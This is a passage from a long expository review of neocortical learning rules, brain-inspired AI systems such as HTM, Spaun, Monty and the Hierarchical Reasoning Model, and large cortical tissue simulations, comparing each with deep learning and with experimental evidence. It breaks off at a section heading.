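A rival family of rules relies on the shape of pyramidal cells. A large pyramidal cell in layer 5 has one set of dendrites near its cell body, where much of the input from lower areas arrives, and a long apical dendrite that reaches the surface of the cortex, where much of the feedback from higher areas arrives. Jordan Guerguiev, Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards proposed in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017) that the cell uses this separation for learning. The lower dendrites would handle the signal itself, and the apical dendrite would receive the information needed to correct it. (Numenta's neuron model also gives dendrites a job of their own, but a different one.)

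The apical dendrite still has to extract an error from the feedback. In a model that João Sacramento and colleagues published in 2018, nearby inhibitory cells learn to imitate the predicted feedback and cancel it. When the feedback is as predicted, the dendrite stays quiet. When an answer from outside changes the higher area's activity, the uncancelled feedback is the error. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, Galloni and colleagues use much the same subtraction in a network that also keeps excitatory and inhibitory cells separate, as the brain does. But the cancellation has to be very precise, and von Hünerbein and colleagues think it is unclear whether useful errors would get through more than two areas.

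Burst rules solve a different part of the problem, which is how a cell with a single axon can send out both its signal and its error. Pyramidal cells sometimes fire a burst of several spikes in quick succession. In Burstprop, which Alexandre Payeur and colleagues introduced in 2021, the number of firing events carries the signal, and the fraction of them that are bursts carries the error. Some synapses respond weakly to quick repeats, so a burst affects the next cell about as much as a single spike does. Others respond mainly to quick repeats and so pass on only the bursts. The weights follow the rule

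Δ*W* ∝ (*B* − *P S*) *E*

where *B* is the number of bursts, *S* the number of firing events, *P* the usual fraction of bursts, and *E* the recent activity arriving at the synapse. Take a cell that normally turns 20 per cent of its events into bursts. If 5 of its next 10 events are bursts, the bracket is 5 − 2 = 3, and the active synapses strengthen. If none are, it is −2, and they weaken.

### How the rules perform in machines

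For years, predictive coding matched backpropagation only in shallow networks. In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) measured how its performance declined with depth on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The standard method was less than two percentage points behind backpropagation with five layers, but almost twenty behind with ten. They traced this to errors that were orders of magnitude larger in the layers nearest the output than in the first layers, which therefore learned very little.

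Qi and colleagues amplified the error as it first reached each layer, and based the weight changes partly on the predictions from before the activities settled. With both changes, the ten-layer network nearly caught up. A 15-layer network did too on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 categories, after they also adapted a common method for keeping activities in a stable range. They acknowledge that storing the earlier predictions makes the method less biologically plausible.

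In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained much deeper networks, with 128 layers, by rescaling the connections so that activity neither dies out nor explodes as it passes through. They used only two easy sets of small grey images, and reached about 98 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and about 89 per cent on items of clothing. Francesco Innocenti's thesis, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), still describes training networks of more than ten layers on large datasets as the main challenge, "let alone large language models trained on trillions of tokens".

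The most demanding result so far is on the full ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network with nudging. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 13.2 per cent of the test images, compared with 12.2 per cent for the same network trained with backpropagation. Nudging did about as well as setting the output closer to the answer on an easier dataset, but much better on a harder one.

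| Rule | Dataset | Layers | Accuracy | With backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding (Qi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Standard predictive coding (Qi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 72.8% | 92.2% |
| Modified predictive coding (Qi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Modified predictive coding (Qi and colleagues) | Tiny ImageNet | 15 | 53.0% | 53.2% |
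| Predictive coding with nudging (Kerjan and colleagues) | ImageNet | 10 | 66.2% | 67.7% |

The ImageNet result is progress, since earlier predictive coding networks had worked only on much smaller datasets. It roughly matches what ordinary networks achieved in 2013. AlexNet, which set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had a comparable error of 15.3 per cent, and the winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest got below 7 per cent.

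Dendritic and burst rules have a weaker record. *Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) introduces a rule that performs better than earlier biologically plausible rules, but those performed poorly. Burst models that use actual spikes have solved only small problems, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The versions that classify images use smooth average rates instead, so they perform better but are less like real cortical cells, which send spikes. A rule that subtracts one signal from another works well with averages, but with spikes a small difference in timing can turn an error of zero into a large one.

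### Evidence from living cortex

Experiments provide good evidence for signals like those in predictive coding. Georg Keller's group had mice run through a virtual tunnel that moved past at their own speed. When the picture briefly froze, some cells in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex fired strongly, as predictive coding says error cells should. This response was weaker in mice that grew up without any link between their running and what they saw, so it depends on experience. Other groups have found similar responses in motor and auditory areas.

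Classic predictive coding also requires errors to pass upwards at every level. Von Hünerbein and colleagues cite an ongoing study by OpenScope, a shared programme of recordings in mice, which suggests that error signals only partly reach the higher areas. This is a problem for the original theory, but not for versions in which predictions travel upwards and errors stay mostly local. A cell that fires when something unexpected happens may also be directing the animal's attention to it rather than signalling an error. To confirm the rule, researchers would have to show that synapses change by the amount the rule predicts from the error.

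The mechanism behind the burst rules is well established. When the apical dendrite and the cell body of a layer 5 cell receive input together, a single spike can turn into a burst, and in tissue slices such bursts determine whether synapses strengthen or weaken. Richard Naud and colleagues reported in 2024 that the fraction of bursts in live animals followed errors in a detection task. The signed version of the rule, which makes learning more stable by using long bursts for positive errors and short ones for negative errors, has little experimental support.

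In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) reported the most direct test of whether cells get individual teaching signals. They trained mice to control a display with two intermixed groups of four or five layer 5 cells each. Because the experimenters chose which cells controlled the display and how, they knew which way each cell's activity ought to change, which researchers almost never know about a cortical cell. The signals in the apical dendrites differed according to each cell's role in the task and predicted how its activity would change with learning. A chemical that spreads evenly through the tissue could not produce this pattern. Disrupting the signals also impaired learning. This is the best evidence yet that the cortex assigns credit cell by cell, but it doesn't identify the equation that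 the synapses follow.

A newer experiment supports the idea that one cell can hold two signals at once. The Chinese newspaper report *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策“微观密码”* (郑, 2026) describes work by Xu Ninglong's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Mice sorted tones into high and low, but the boundary moved without warning, so the same tone sometimes required the opposite choice. In layer 5 cells of the auditory cortex, the apical dendrites mainly represented the rule the mouse was following, while the cell bodies mainly represented the sound. When the researchers suppressed the dendrites, the signal for the mouse's choice became much weaker. The experiment doesn't show that errors travel the same way, because the dendrites carried context and the task tested decisions by trained animals.

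Some of the clearest results on dendrites and learning come from the hippocampus, which is outside the neocortex. Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan* (2026) describes a study in which researchers moved a reward within a virtual space that mice already knew. The cell bodies adapted at once, but some dendrites kept their old pattern of activity. Hippocampal cells can also learn a location from a single visit, when a long electrical event in the dendrites strengthens synapses that were active seconds before or after it. This rule differs from Hebb's and could account for some of the fast learning described in Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026). If the neocortex also uses several rules, finding one of them will not be enough to reproduce how it learns.

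### How much a single neuron computes

Most of these models treat a neuron, or each of its few compartments, as a device that adds up its inputs. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced this simplification in 1943, when they described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off (Quanta Magazine, *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how much this simplification leaves out in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed random patterns of input spikes to a detailed computer model of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. One hidden layer was enough when the researchers removed the cell model's NMDA receptors, which make dendrites respond disproportionately to inputs that arrive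 together.

People often take this to mean that a brain needs far more computing power than its number of neurons suggests, which is a reasonable concern for a tissue copy that has to reproduce every spike. One of the successful networks had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all. Replacing each of 16 billion neurons with such a network would take about 14 trillion units, all updated every millisecond. But Beniaguev and colleagues did not show that this method needs the least computation, and the cell model they imitated may itself be wrong in places.

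The result implies much less for an algorithm copy. Predicting every spike of a cell is a different task from doing the cell's useful work, and some of the detail may not matter to the brain. Von Hünerbein and colleagues add that if a deep network of simple units can imitate a neuron, then simple units can do everything that neurons of this kind do. In their view, dendrites serve to keep the signal and the error apart, and a few compartments would be enough for that.

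### Whether any rule passes both tests

No learning rule has yet been confirmed in the cortex and also proved competitive with backpropagation across the range of tasks it handles. Predictive coding comes closest in machines, but mostly through changes that make it less like a brain. The most accurate version of the ImageNet network has to settle twice for each image and compare the results. It also applies identical weights at every position in the image, and no known mechanism would keep separate synapses identical. Dendritic rules have better biological evidence, but it supports them only as a group. Nobody has measured enough changing synapses in a learning animal to choose between them.

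Finding the cortex's learning rule might also matter less than advocates of an artificial neocortex hope. In the experiments by Kerjan and colleagues, accuracy depended much more on the measure of error and other training settings than on whether the network used backpropagation. If the cortex approximates backpropagation, engineers already have a method that adjusts weights at least as well, and something else must explain why people learn from so few examples. The ImageNet network went through its 1.28 million photographs 50 times, while a person can learn to recognise a new cup in about a minute.

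## Working machines built on theories of the neocortex

Several groups have tried to build machines that learn new things as quickly as a person learns a cup, without waiting for neuroscientists to work out the neocortex's learning rule. Each group designed its machine around another feature of the neocortex, such as its sparse activity or its columns. Most of the resulting machines are partial attempts at an algorithm copy. A high score does not by itself support the theory behind a machine, because the cortical feature may have contributed little to the score.

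### Sparse codes and hierarchical temporal memory

Jeff Hawkins writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex* that only 1 or 2 per cent of neocortical neurons fire at any instant. He thinks this sparseness is essential to intelligence. Numenta's first major system, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), similarly represents each input with a small set of active cells among thousands of inactive ones.

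The appeal of sparse codes is that a cell can recognise a large pattern from a small sample of it. Suppose there are 10,000 cells, of which 200 are active. A detector on one dendrite has synapses from 15 of the 200 cells in the pattern it has learned, and it responds only if all 15 are active. When some other, random pattern appears, the chance that the first of the 15 cells is active is 200 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the next is 199 in 9,999, and so on:

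*P* = 200/10,000 × 199/9,999 × … × 186/9,986 ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>−26</sup>

If the detector had received a new random pattern every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one false match would be less than 1 in 100,000.

This detector is fragile because it fails if one of its 15 cells stays silent. In *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, Ahmad and Hawkins (2016) therefore give the detector more synapses than it needs. With 30 synapses and a threshold of any 15, it still works when half its cells are silent. False matches become more likely, because there are about 155 million ways to choose 15 cells from 30, but the chance of one is still only about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup>. Ahmad and Hawkins note that real dendrites produce a strong local response when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses are active together, which fits these thresholds.

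The calculation assumes that the patterns are unrelated, but useful codes overlap. Hawkins wants the codes for "cat" and "bird" to share the cells that stand for "pet" and "clawed", because the brain would use that overlap to notice that the animals are alike. If two patterns share half their active cells, a 15-synapse detector for one has about a 1 in 58,000 chance of responding to the other. The more tolerant 30-synapse detector will respond more often than not. So sparse codes can represent a huge number of unrelated patterns, but whether a system can tell a cup from a mug depends on how it turns each object into a code.

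In HTM, a hand-designed encoder does that job. *CLAASIC* (Puente and Gregorio, 2016) describes the rest of the system with an example of 2,048 columns of 32 cells each. These columns are much smaller than Mountcastle's. The 40 or so columns that best match the input become active and suppress the others. The active columns strengthen their synapses from active inputs and weaken those from inactive inputs.

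The cells within a column represent context. Suppose HTM has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them, so HTM can predict D in one case and Y in the other. A cell prepares to fire when one of its dendrites detects the pattern that came before. If its column then becomes active, the prepared cell fires alone. If no cell in the column was prepared, they all fire, and some grow synapses to the preceding pattern so that they can predict the column's activation next time. With 40 active columns and 32 cells in each, HTM can represent the same input in 32<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, different contexts.

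Numenta mostly used HTM to find anomalies in streams of data, such as the load on a server, where a failed prediction is a sign of trouble. In 2017 Subutai Ahmad and colleagues reported that HTM scored 70.1 out of 100 on a benchmark Numenta had designed, just ahead of a rival's 69.9. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that several such benchmarks, including this one, had unreliable labels. In the benchmark's record of New York taxi trips, they found other days as unusual as the five Numenta had marked.

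Despite its name, this version of HTM had no hierarchy. Puente and Gregorio explain that neuroscientists didn't understand well enough how cortical regions interact, so the algorithm modelled a single region. They also acknowledge that deep learning was already better at classifying images. Numenta eventually stopped developing HTM and instead used sparseness to make ordinary neural networks run faster.

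### The recursive cortical network

Dileep George, one of Numenta's founders, left and co-founded Vicarious in 2010. His group's recursive cortical network was modelled on other features of the visual cortex. It handles outlines separately from surfaces, links neighbouring units so that contours continue smoothly, and sends predictions from higher levels back to lower ones.

The network models how each letter could produce an image. Some of its units represent features, such as a corner, and need all the parts of the feature to be present. Others represent a choice between slightly shifted versions of one feature, which allows a letter to stretch or lean. Links between these choices keep them compatible, so an outline stays continuous when it bends. To read a word, the network first passes evidence upwards to find candidate letters, then works back down to assign edges to letters, even where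 letters overlap.

George and colleagues tested the network on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep out automated programs, and published the results in *Science* in 2017. The network read 66.6 per cent of Google's reCAPTCHAs without a mistake, and between 57 and 65 per cent of three other types. Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1 per cent of them. A conventional network was more accurate on reCAPTCHA, but it needed about 50,000 times as much training data, and its accuracy fell to 38 per cent when the gaps between letters were 15 per cent wider.

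This result strongly supports building assumptions about shape into a network. It is weaker evidence about the cortex, because an engineer could have chosen the same assumptions without knowing any neuroscience. The task also suited those assumptions, since letters consist almost entirely of outlines, while many everyday objects are easier to recognise by texture or surroundings. Vicarious later turned to robots for warehouses and factories, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022.

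### Spaun

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo described Spaun, a broader system than either of these, in *Science* in 2012. It has 2.5 million model neurons that communicate by spikes, divided among about 20 brain areas, including the basal ganglia and thalamus as well as parts of the neocortex. It receives images of digits and symbols through a 28 × 28 pixel eye and responds by drawing with a simulated arm.

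Its main idea is that the cortex compresses information into short lists of numbers, which Eliasmith calls semantic pointers. A population of spiking neurons represents each list. To remember the digits 4 and 7 in order, Spaun combines each with a pointer for its position and adds the results:

memory = FIRST ⊛ FOUR + SECOND ⊛ SEVEN

The symbol ⊛ stands for circular convolution, which mixes two lists of numbers into one of the same length. Its entries are (*a* ⊛ *b*)<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *a*<sub>*k*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*−*k*</sub>, where the index *j*−*k* wraps around. To recall the second digit, Spaun convolves the memory with an approximate inverse of SECOND. The result is SEVEN plus some noise, which increases with the number of digits stored. The model basal ganglia select each step by comparing the current contents of the cortex with stored rules.

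Spaun performed eight tasks, including copying a digit's handwriting, counting, recalling a list and completing simple patterns. A symbol at the start specified the task. Spaun recognised about 94 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with about 98 per cent for people. Like people, it recalled the first and last digits of a list better than the middle ones. It took about 0.4 seconds per counting step, which is within the human range.

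The designers supplied much of this ability by calculating most of the connection strengths in advance and training the visual part separately. Spaun could learn from rewards which of several options to choose, but it couldn't learn a ninth task. It needed about two and a half hours of computing for each simulated second. A 2018 version had 6.6 million neurons and could do more tasks. As an algorithm copy, Spaun suggests how spiking neurons could carry out several kinds of thinking with shared parts, but it explains little about how a brain would learn to do so.

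### The Thousand Brains theory and Monty

Hawkins returned to learning with the Thousand Brains theory, in which every cortical column learns models of complete objects. In the traditional view, the visual cortex recognises a cup in stages, from edges to parts to the whole. Hawkins proposes that each column stores what it senses and where on the object it senses it, using a reference frame, which is a set of coordinates fixed to the object. He compares the result to a computer-aided design file, which describes an object in three dimensions rather than from one view, as a photograph does.

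Numenta first modelled this with simulated neurons. *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model* (Kawakami, 2025) summarises the model, in which each column has three layers. In some simulations, the sensory layer had 2,400 cells and the output layer had 4,096. The third layer tracked location with cells like the grid cells that help a rat know where it is.

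Monty, the first working system based on the theory, replaces those neurons with ordinary geometry. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024), in *The Thousand Brains Project*, set out its design, and Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, published the first measurements. With a cup, Monty works as follows:

1. A sensor module looks at a small patch of the surface through a simulated camera that also measures depth. It reports the location of the point at the centre, the direction the surface faces there, the directions in which it curves, and its colour.
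2. During training, a learning module, which plays the part of a column, receives the name of the object and its true orientation. It starts an empty reference frame, follows the sensor's movements, and stores what it senses at each location. Learning amounts to adding points to a list.
3. To recognise an object, the module begins with many hypotheses, such as "the rim of the cup, with the cup on its side". It works out possible orientations from the first observation, so it can recognise orientations that it never saw in training.
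4. After each movement, the module calculates where the sensor should now be under each hypothesis, and compares the new observation with the points stored nearby. Each hypothesis gains or loses support. A wrong surface direction can count against a hypothesis, but a wrong colour can't, which makes shape matter more.
5. The module can choose the next movement itself. If a mug and a soup can are the leading candidates, it moves to where the mug's handle should be.
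6. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest. If that never happens, it gives its best guess after a fixed number of steps, for example 500.

Several learning modules can also vote. Suppose one receives input from a finger on the rim and another from a finger lower down. The first calculates where the second finger would be under each of its hypotheses and sends those predictions to the second module. The second module then gives more support to hypotheses that match the predictions about the object, its orientation and the finger's position, so it isn't enough for both fingers to be touching something that could belong to a cup.

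Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, each of which it had studied from 14 angles:

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noisy sensors and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Same, with every object turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

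The orientation errors cover only trials in which Monty identified the object correctly. Monty had never seen these objects in blue, so the blue test supports the claim that it depends mainly on shape. Deliberate movements helped less than the theory might suggest. When Monty could already follow curves over a surface, choosing where to look next raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

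### Is Monty's comparison with deep learning fair?

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, networks that apply the transformer design to images. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50 per cent correctly, compared with about 30 per cent for a transformer trained from scratch. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs learned to name the objects about as efficiently as Monty, but was much worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one at a time, Monty remembered nearly all of them, while the transformer largely forgot the earlier ones.

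Monty's training took about 528 million times fewer calculations than the training of the transformer that had first learned from photographs. Nearly all of that transformer's calculations came from 90 passes through 14 million photographs, which taught it far more than the 77 objects. Learning the objects themselves took only 25 passes through 1,078 images. Engineers can download a transformer with the earlier training already done, and if that training is left out, the ratio falls to about 11,000. For the transformer trained from scratch, which needed 75 passes, the ratio is about 34,000.

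These are still large differences, but Monty starts with knowledge that the transformers have to learn. Its design already includes three-dimensional space, rigid rotation and a way to extract surface directions from depth. The photographs that the transformer had trained on contained no depth information. To keep the data equal, Leadholm and colleagues also didn't let the transformers train on altered copies of the images, which is a standard way to learn from small datasets. The rules also disadvantaged Monty by making it look from one fixed position.

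The memory test has a similar problem. Monty keeps a separate list for each object, so a new object can't overwrite an old one. Engineers often reduce forgetting in ordinary networks by storing some old examples and mixing them with new ones, but the transformer wasn't trained that way. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty stored only about 4 million numbers, while the transformer had 86 million. They also cite earlier work in which a related model with a fixed capacity resisted forgetting.

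Testing Monty against a robotics program that recognises objects by their geometry would have been more informative. Leadholm and colleagues discuss one from 2014 that tracked hypotheses about an object in a humanoid robot's hand, but they didn't compare Monty with it. Their experiments make a good case for learning objects by moving over them and storing their shapes, but don't show that Monty's resemblance to cortical columns gives it an advantage over other systems that do the same.

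Monty hasn't gone far beyond this task. Leadholm and colleagues say they have yet to test it on moving objects, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. The experiments also relied on training with labels, although Monty is meant to learn mostly without them.

### A model that learned categories like an animal

Researchers at Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University built a model that stays closer to biology. *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code* (Pathak, Brincat and colleagues, 2025) describes how they joined small circuits of spiking neurons into a model with a cortex, a brainstem, a striatum (the main input area of the basal ganglia), and a group of cells that release the chemical acetylcholine. In the cortical circuits, excitatory cells compete by activating inhibitory cells that silence their rivals.

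The model received patterns of dots and had to learn which of two categories each belonged to. At first, bursts of acetylcholine made it vary its answers. As it learned, stronger connections in the cortex and striatum suppressed those bursts, and its choices became more consistent. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* reports that the model improved with almost the same erratic progress as laboratory animals, although the team hadn't trained it on any data from them. Rhythms in its cortex and striatum also became more synchronised during learning, as they do in animals.

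A similar learning curve is only modest evidence, because many different mechanisms can produce one. The more persuasive evidence is a type of neuron found first in the model and then in animals. About 20 per cent of the model's neurons were active in a way that predicted wrong answers. Richard Granger, the senior author, said the team first took this for a quirk of the model. They then found similar neurons, which nobody had noticed, in existing recordings from animals doing the same task. Earl Miller, a co-author, suggests that such cells help an animal try alternatives in case the rules change, but the finding doesn't establish that.

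The model therefore revealed a previously unknown feature of real brain activity, which Monty and HTM haven't been shown to do. But its task was a choice between two categories. The team has since added more brain regions and chemicals and founded a company, Neuroblox, which plans to use such models to test treatments for brain disorders. That is a good use for a model of a diseased circuit, and it doesn't require general intelligence.

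### Testing whether the brain-inspired part matters

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a research company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has two linked networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, inspired by how different brain areas work at different speeds. According to *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), the model needed only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples to solve hard Sudoku puzzles, mazes and tasks from ARC-AGI. An ARC-AGI task shows a few coloured grids with their transformed versions, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

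The model's reported score of 41 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 attracted wide attention, so ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested it. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32 per cent on non-public tasks, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

ARC Prize then replaced the two linked networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer scored within about five percentage points of the original system, even though nobody had tuned its settings and it used less computing. Repeated revision, which is much less brain-specific, had a larger effect. The system feeds its draft answer back in and revises it, and one round of revision raised the score by 13 points. Going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

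ARC Prize also found that the system mostly learned the particular tasks on which it would be tested. It trained on their worked examples, though not on the answers it had to produce. When the researchers removed all the other training tasks, it still scored 31 per cent. Each task had an identifying code, and the system, unlike a person facing an unfamiliar puzzle, could do nothing with a task whose code wasn't in its training data.

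Later work supports the conclusion that the two-speed design was not essential. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has a single network of about 7 million parameters, and ARC Prize lists its scores as about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes much of the two-speed model's gain to repeated processing. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) trace part of the Tiny Recursive Model's score to a vote over many rotated or recoloured versions of each task. One could also call repeated processing brain-inspired, because the cortex has many loops, but engineers have used it for decades.

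### Why these systems have stayed small

None of these systems learns a wide range of tasks. HTM and the recursive cortical network found only narrow practical uses. Spaun, which has the most varied abilities, has about one neuron for every 6,400 in a human neocortex, assuming the neocortex has 16 billion.

Their supporters can reasonably blame some of this on hardware. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a deep network does. HTM instead keeps changing which cells connect to which, and Puente and Gregorio explain that graphics processors are poorly suited to this. The software could handle only a few thousand columns. Puente and Gregorio estimated that a specialised chip could run HTM 10,000 times faster.

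Faster hardware helps only if a larger system works better, and there is little evidence that it does. The computing Monty needs for recognition rises in direct proportion to the number of objects it has learned, so 7,700 objects would need about 100 times as much as 77 unless its designers find a way to share parts between object models. When Leadholm and colleagues gave Monty more learning modules, it recognised objects in fewer steps, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

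## Simulations that copy cortical tissue cell by cell

Researchers have had no trouble building large simulations of cortical tissue. The biggest now have 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a whole human brain, compared with 2.5 million in Spaun. Researchers build these models from measurements of real cells rather than from a theory of how the cortex learns, then run them and check whether they behave like tissue. The simulations are attempts at a tissue copy. They would also help with an algorithm copy if the model cells began to learn, but in most of the models the synapses can't change.

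### How a tissue simulation is built

The modeller first decides how much of each neuron to include. A point neuron has no shape, only a voltage *V* that rises with its input and leaks back towards a resting value:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = *V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V* + *RI*

Here *I* is the input current, *R* is the cell's electrical resistance, and *τ* sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the computer records a spike and resets the voltage. For example, a cell might rest at −65 millivolts, fire at −50 and have a *τ* of 10 milliseconds. A steady input that would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts brings it to the threshold after 10 × ln(20/5), or about 13.9 milliseconds. With a pause of 2 milliseconds after each spike, the cell fires about 63 times a second. An input that would raise the voltage by only 14 millivolts never makes the cell fire, because the threshold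 is 15 millivolts above rest.

A branching model divides the cell's dendrites into compartments, each with a voltage of its own:

*C* d*V*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *g*<sub>*ij*</sub> (*V*<sub>*j*</sub> − *V*<sub>*i*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *g*<sub>*k*</sub> (*E*<sub>*k*</sub> − *V*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first sum is the current from neighbouring compartments. The second is the current through each kind of ion channel and synapse, where *g*<sub>*k*</sub> measures how open the channels are and *E*<sub>*k*</sub> is the voltage at which their current stops. A cell with 300 compartments needs 300 of these equations, plus others that describe how the channels open and close.

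Next the modeller places the cells at the densities anatomists have measured in each layer, and connects them. Nobody has a complete map of the wiring in any mammal's neocortex, so modellers estimate the connections statistically. For a small patch, experimenters record from pairs of cells in slices and estimate how often one type connects to another. If the model cells have realistic branches, a program can also find where axons pass close to dendrites. For a human brain, the main source is diffusion imaging, a kind of MRI scan that traces bundles of fibres. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) used these scans in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, and acknowledged that the scans don't show which way signals travel. The computer then chooses individual connections at random according to the statistics, so the wiring resembles an average animal's but doesn't match any particular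 animal's.

The last step before running the simulation is to adjust the synapse strengths until the cells fire at plausible rates. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of undisturbed activity often can't determine these strengths, because many combinations produce the same activity. Tests of a tissue copy must therefore also include disturbances.

### IBM's cat-scale run

In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM, working with researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* reports that the title of the team's paper gives the size as 10<sup>9</sup> neurons and 10<sup>13</sup> synapses. More precisely, the simulation had 1.6 billion point neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, and it ran hundreds of times slower than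 real time.

Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the model was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity" (eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*). He objected that its neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels and that its synapses were trivial, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009). Some of the bitterness came from an earlier partnership. IBM and Markram's institution had started Blue Brain together in 2005, partly to show off IBM's fastest supercomputer, but the relationship soured when Modha began a competing project at IBM, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

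Modha had said before the announcement that the model couldn't do what a cat's brain does. He insisted to journalists that it was cat-*scale* and not a cat brain, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). The run won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, and deserved it by that standard because it kept about 147,000 processors almost equally busy. The model's synapses could change with the timing of spikes, but the team was studying the machine's speed and the spread of activity, and didn't test whether the model could learn anything a cat learns. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has, and that model couldn't do what a brain does either.

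Markram was right that the number of neurons in a model did not show that it worked like a cat's brain, but it is less clear that more detailed neurons were the remedy. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist quoted by IEEE Spectrum, said the field had no theory to identify the basic unit a model must reproduce, which might be the neuron, the synapse or the ion channel. According to the same article, nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues did part of this with a model of more than 125,000 point neurons. When they activated its sugar-sensing cells, activity reached the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts. The model's neurons were about as simple as Modha's, but its wiring came from a map of a real fly's brain.

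### Blue Brain's rat cortex

Markram's group published its model in *Cell* in 2015. It covered about 0.3 cubic millimetres of the touch area of a two-week-old rat's cortex, with 31,000 branching neurons and about 37 million synapses. The group sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and 207 by shape and electrical behaviour. Experimenters had measured only a few of the nearly 2,000 possible kinds of connection between these types, so the group estimated the rest from the geometry of the branches.

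The group then compared the model with experiments they hadn't used to build it. The most interesting result concerned calcium, which affects how reliably synapses transmit. At high calcium levels the model cells fired together in waves, as cells do in some slice experiments. At lower levels they fired more independently, as in live animals. The model also reproduced a finding from living cortex that some neurons closely follow the activity of their neighbours while others are largely unaffected by it. These are successes for a model assembled from separate measurements, but they concern the general character of the activity. No cell in the model corresponds to a particular cell in a rat, so the model can't predict when an individual rat neuron will spike.

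The synapses in the 2015 model couldn't learn, and its only sensory input was artificial volleys of spikes from the thalamus. A larger, later version covers eight neighbouring regions with 4.2 million neurons and about 14 billion synapses. András Ecker and colleagues added a rule for lasting synaptic change to a part of it with more than 200,000 neurons, then repeatedly presented several patterns of input. Few synapses changed, the activity stayed stable, and the cells' responses to each pattern became more reliable. This is the nearest that Blue Brain came to a model that learns, although the simulated tissue had no task and its responses had no consequences. The Swiss government's funding ended in 2024, and a new organisation, the Open Brain Institute, now offers the models to other researchers.

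### What the Human Brain Project delivered

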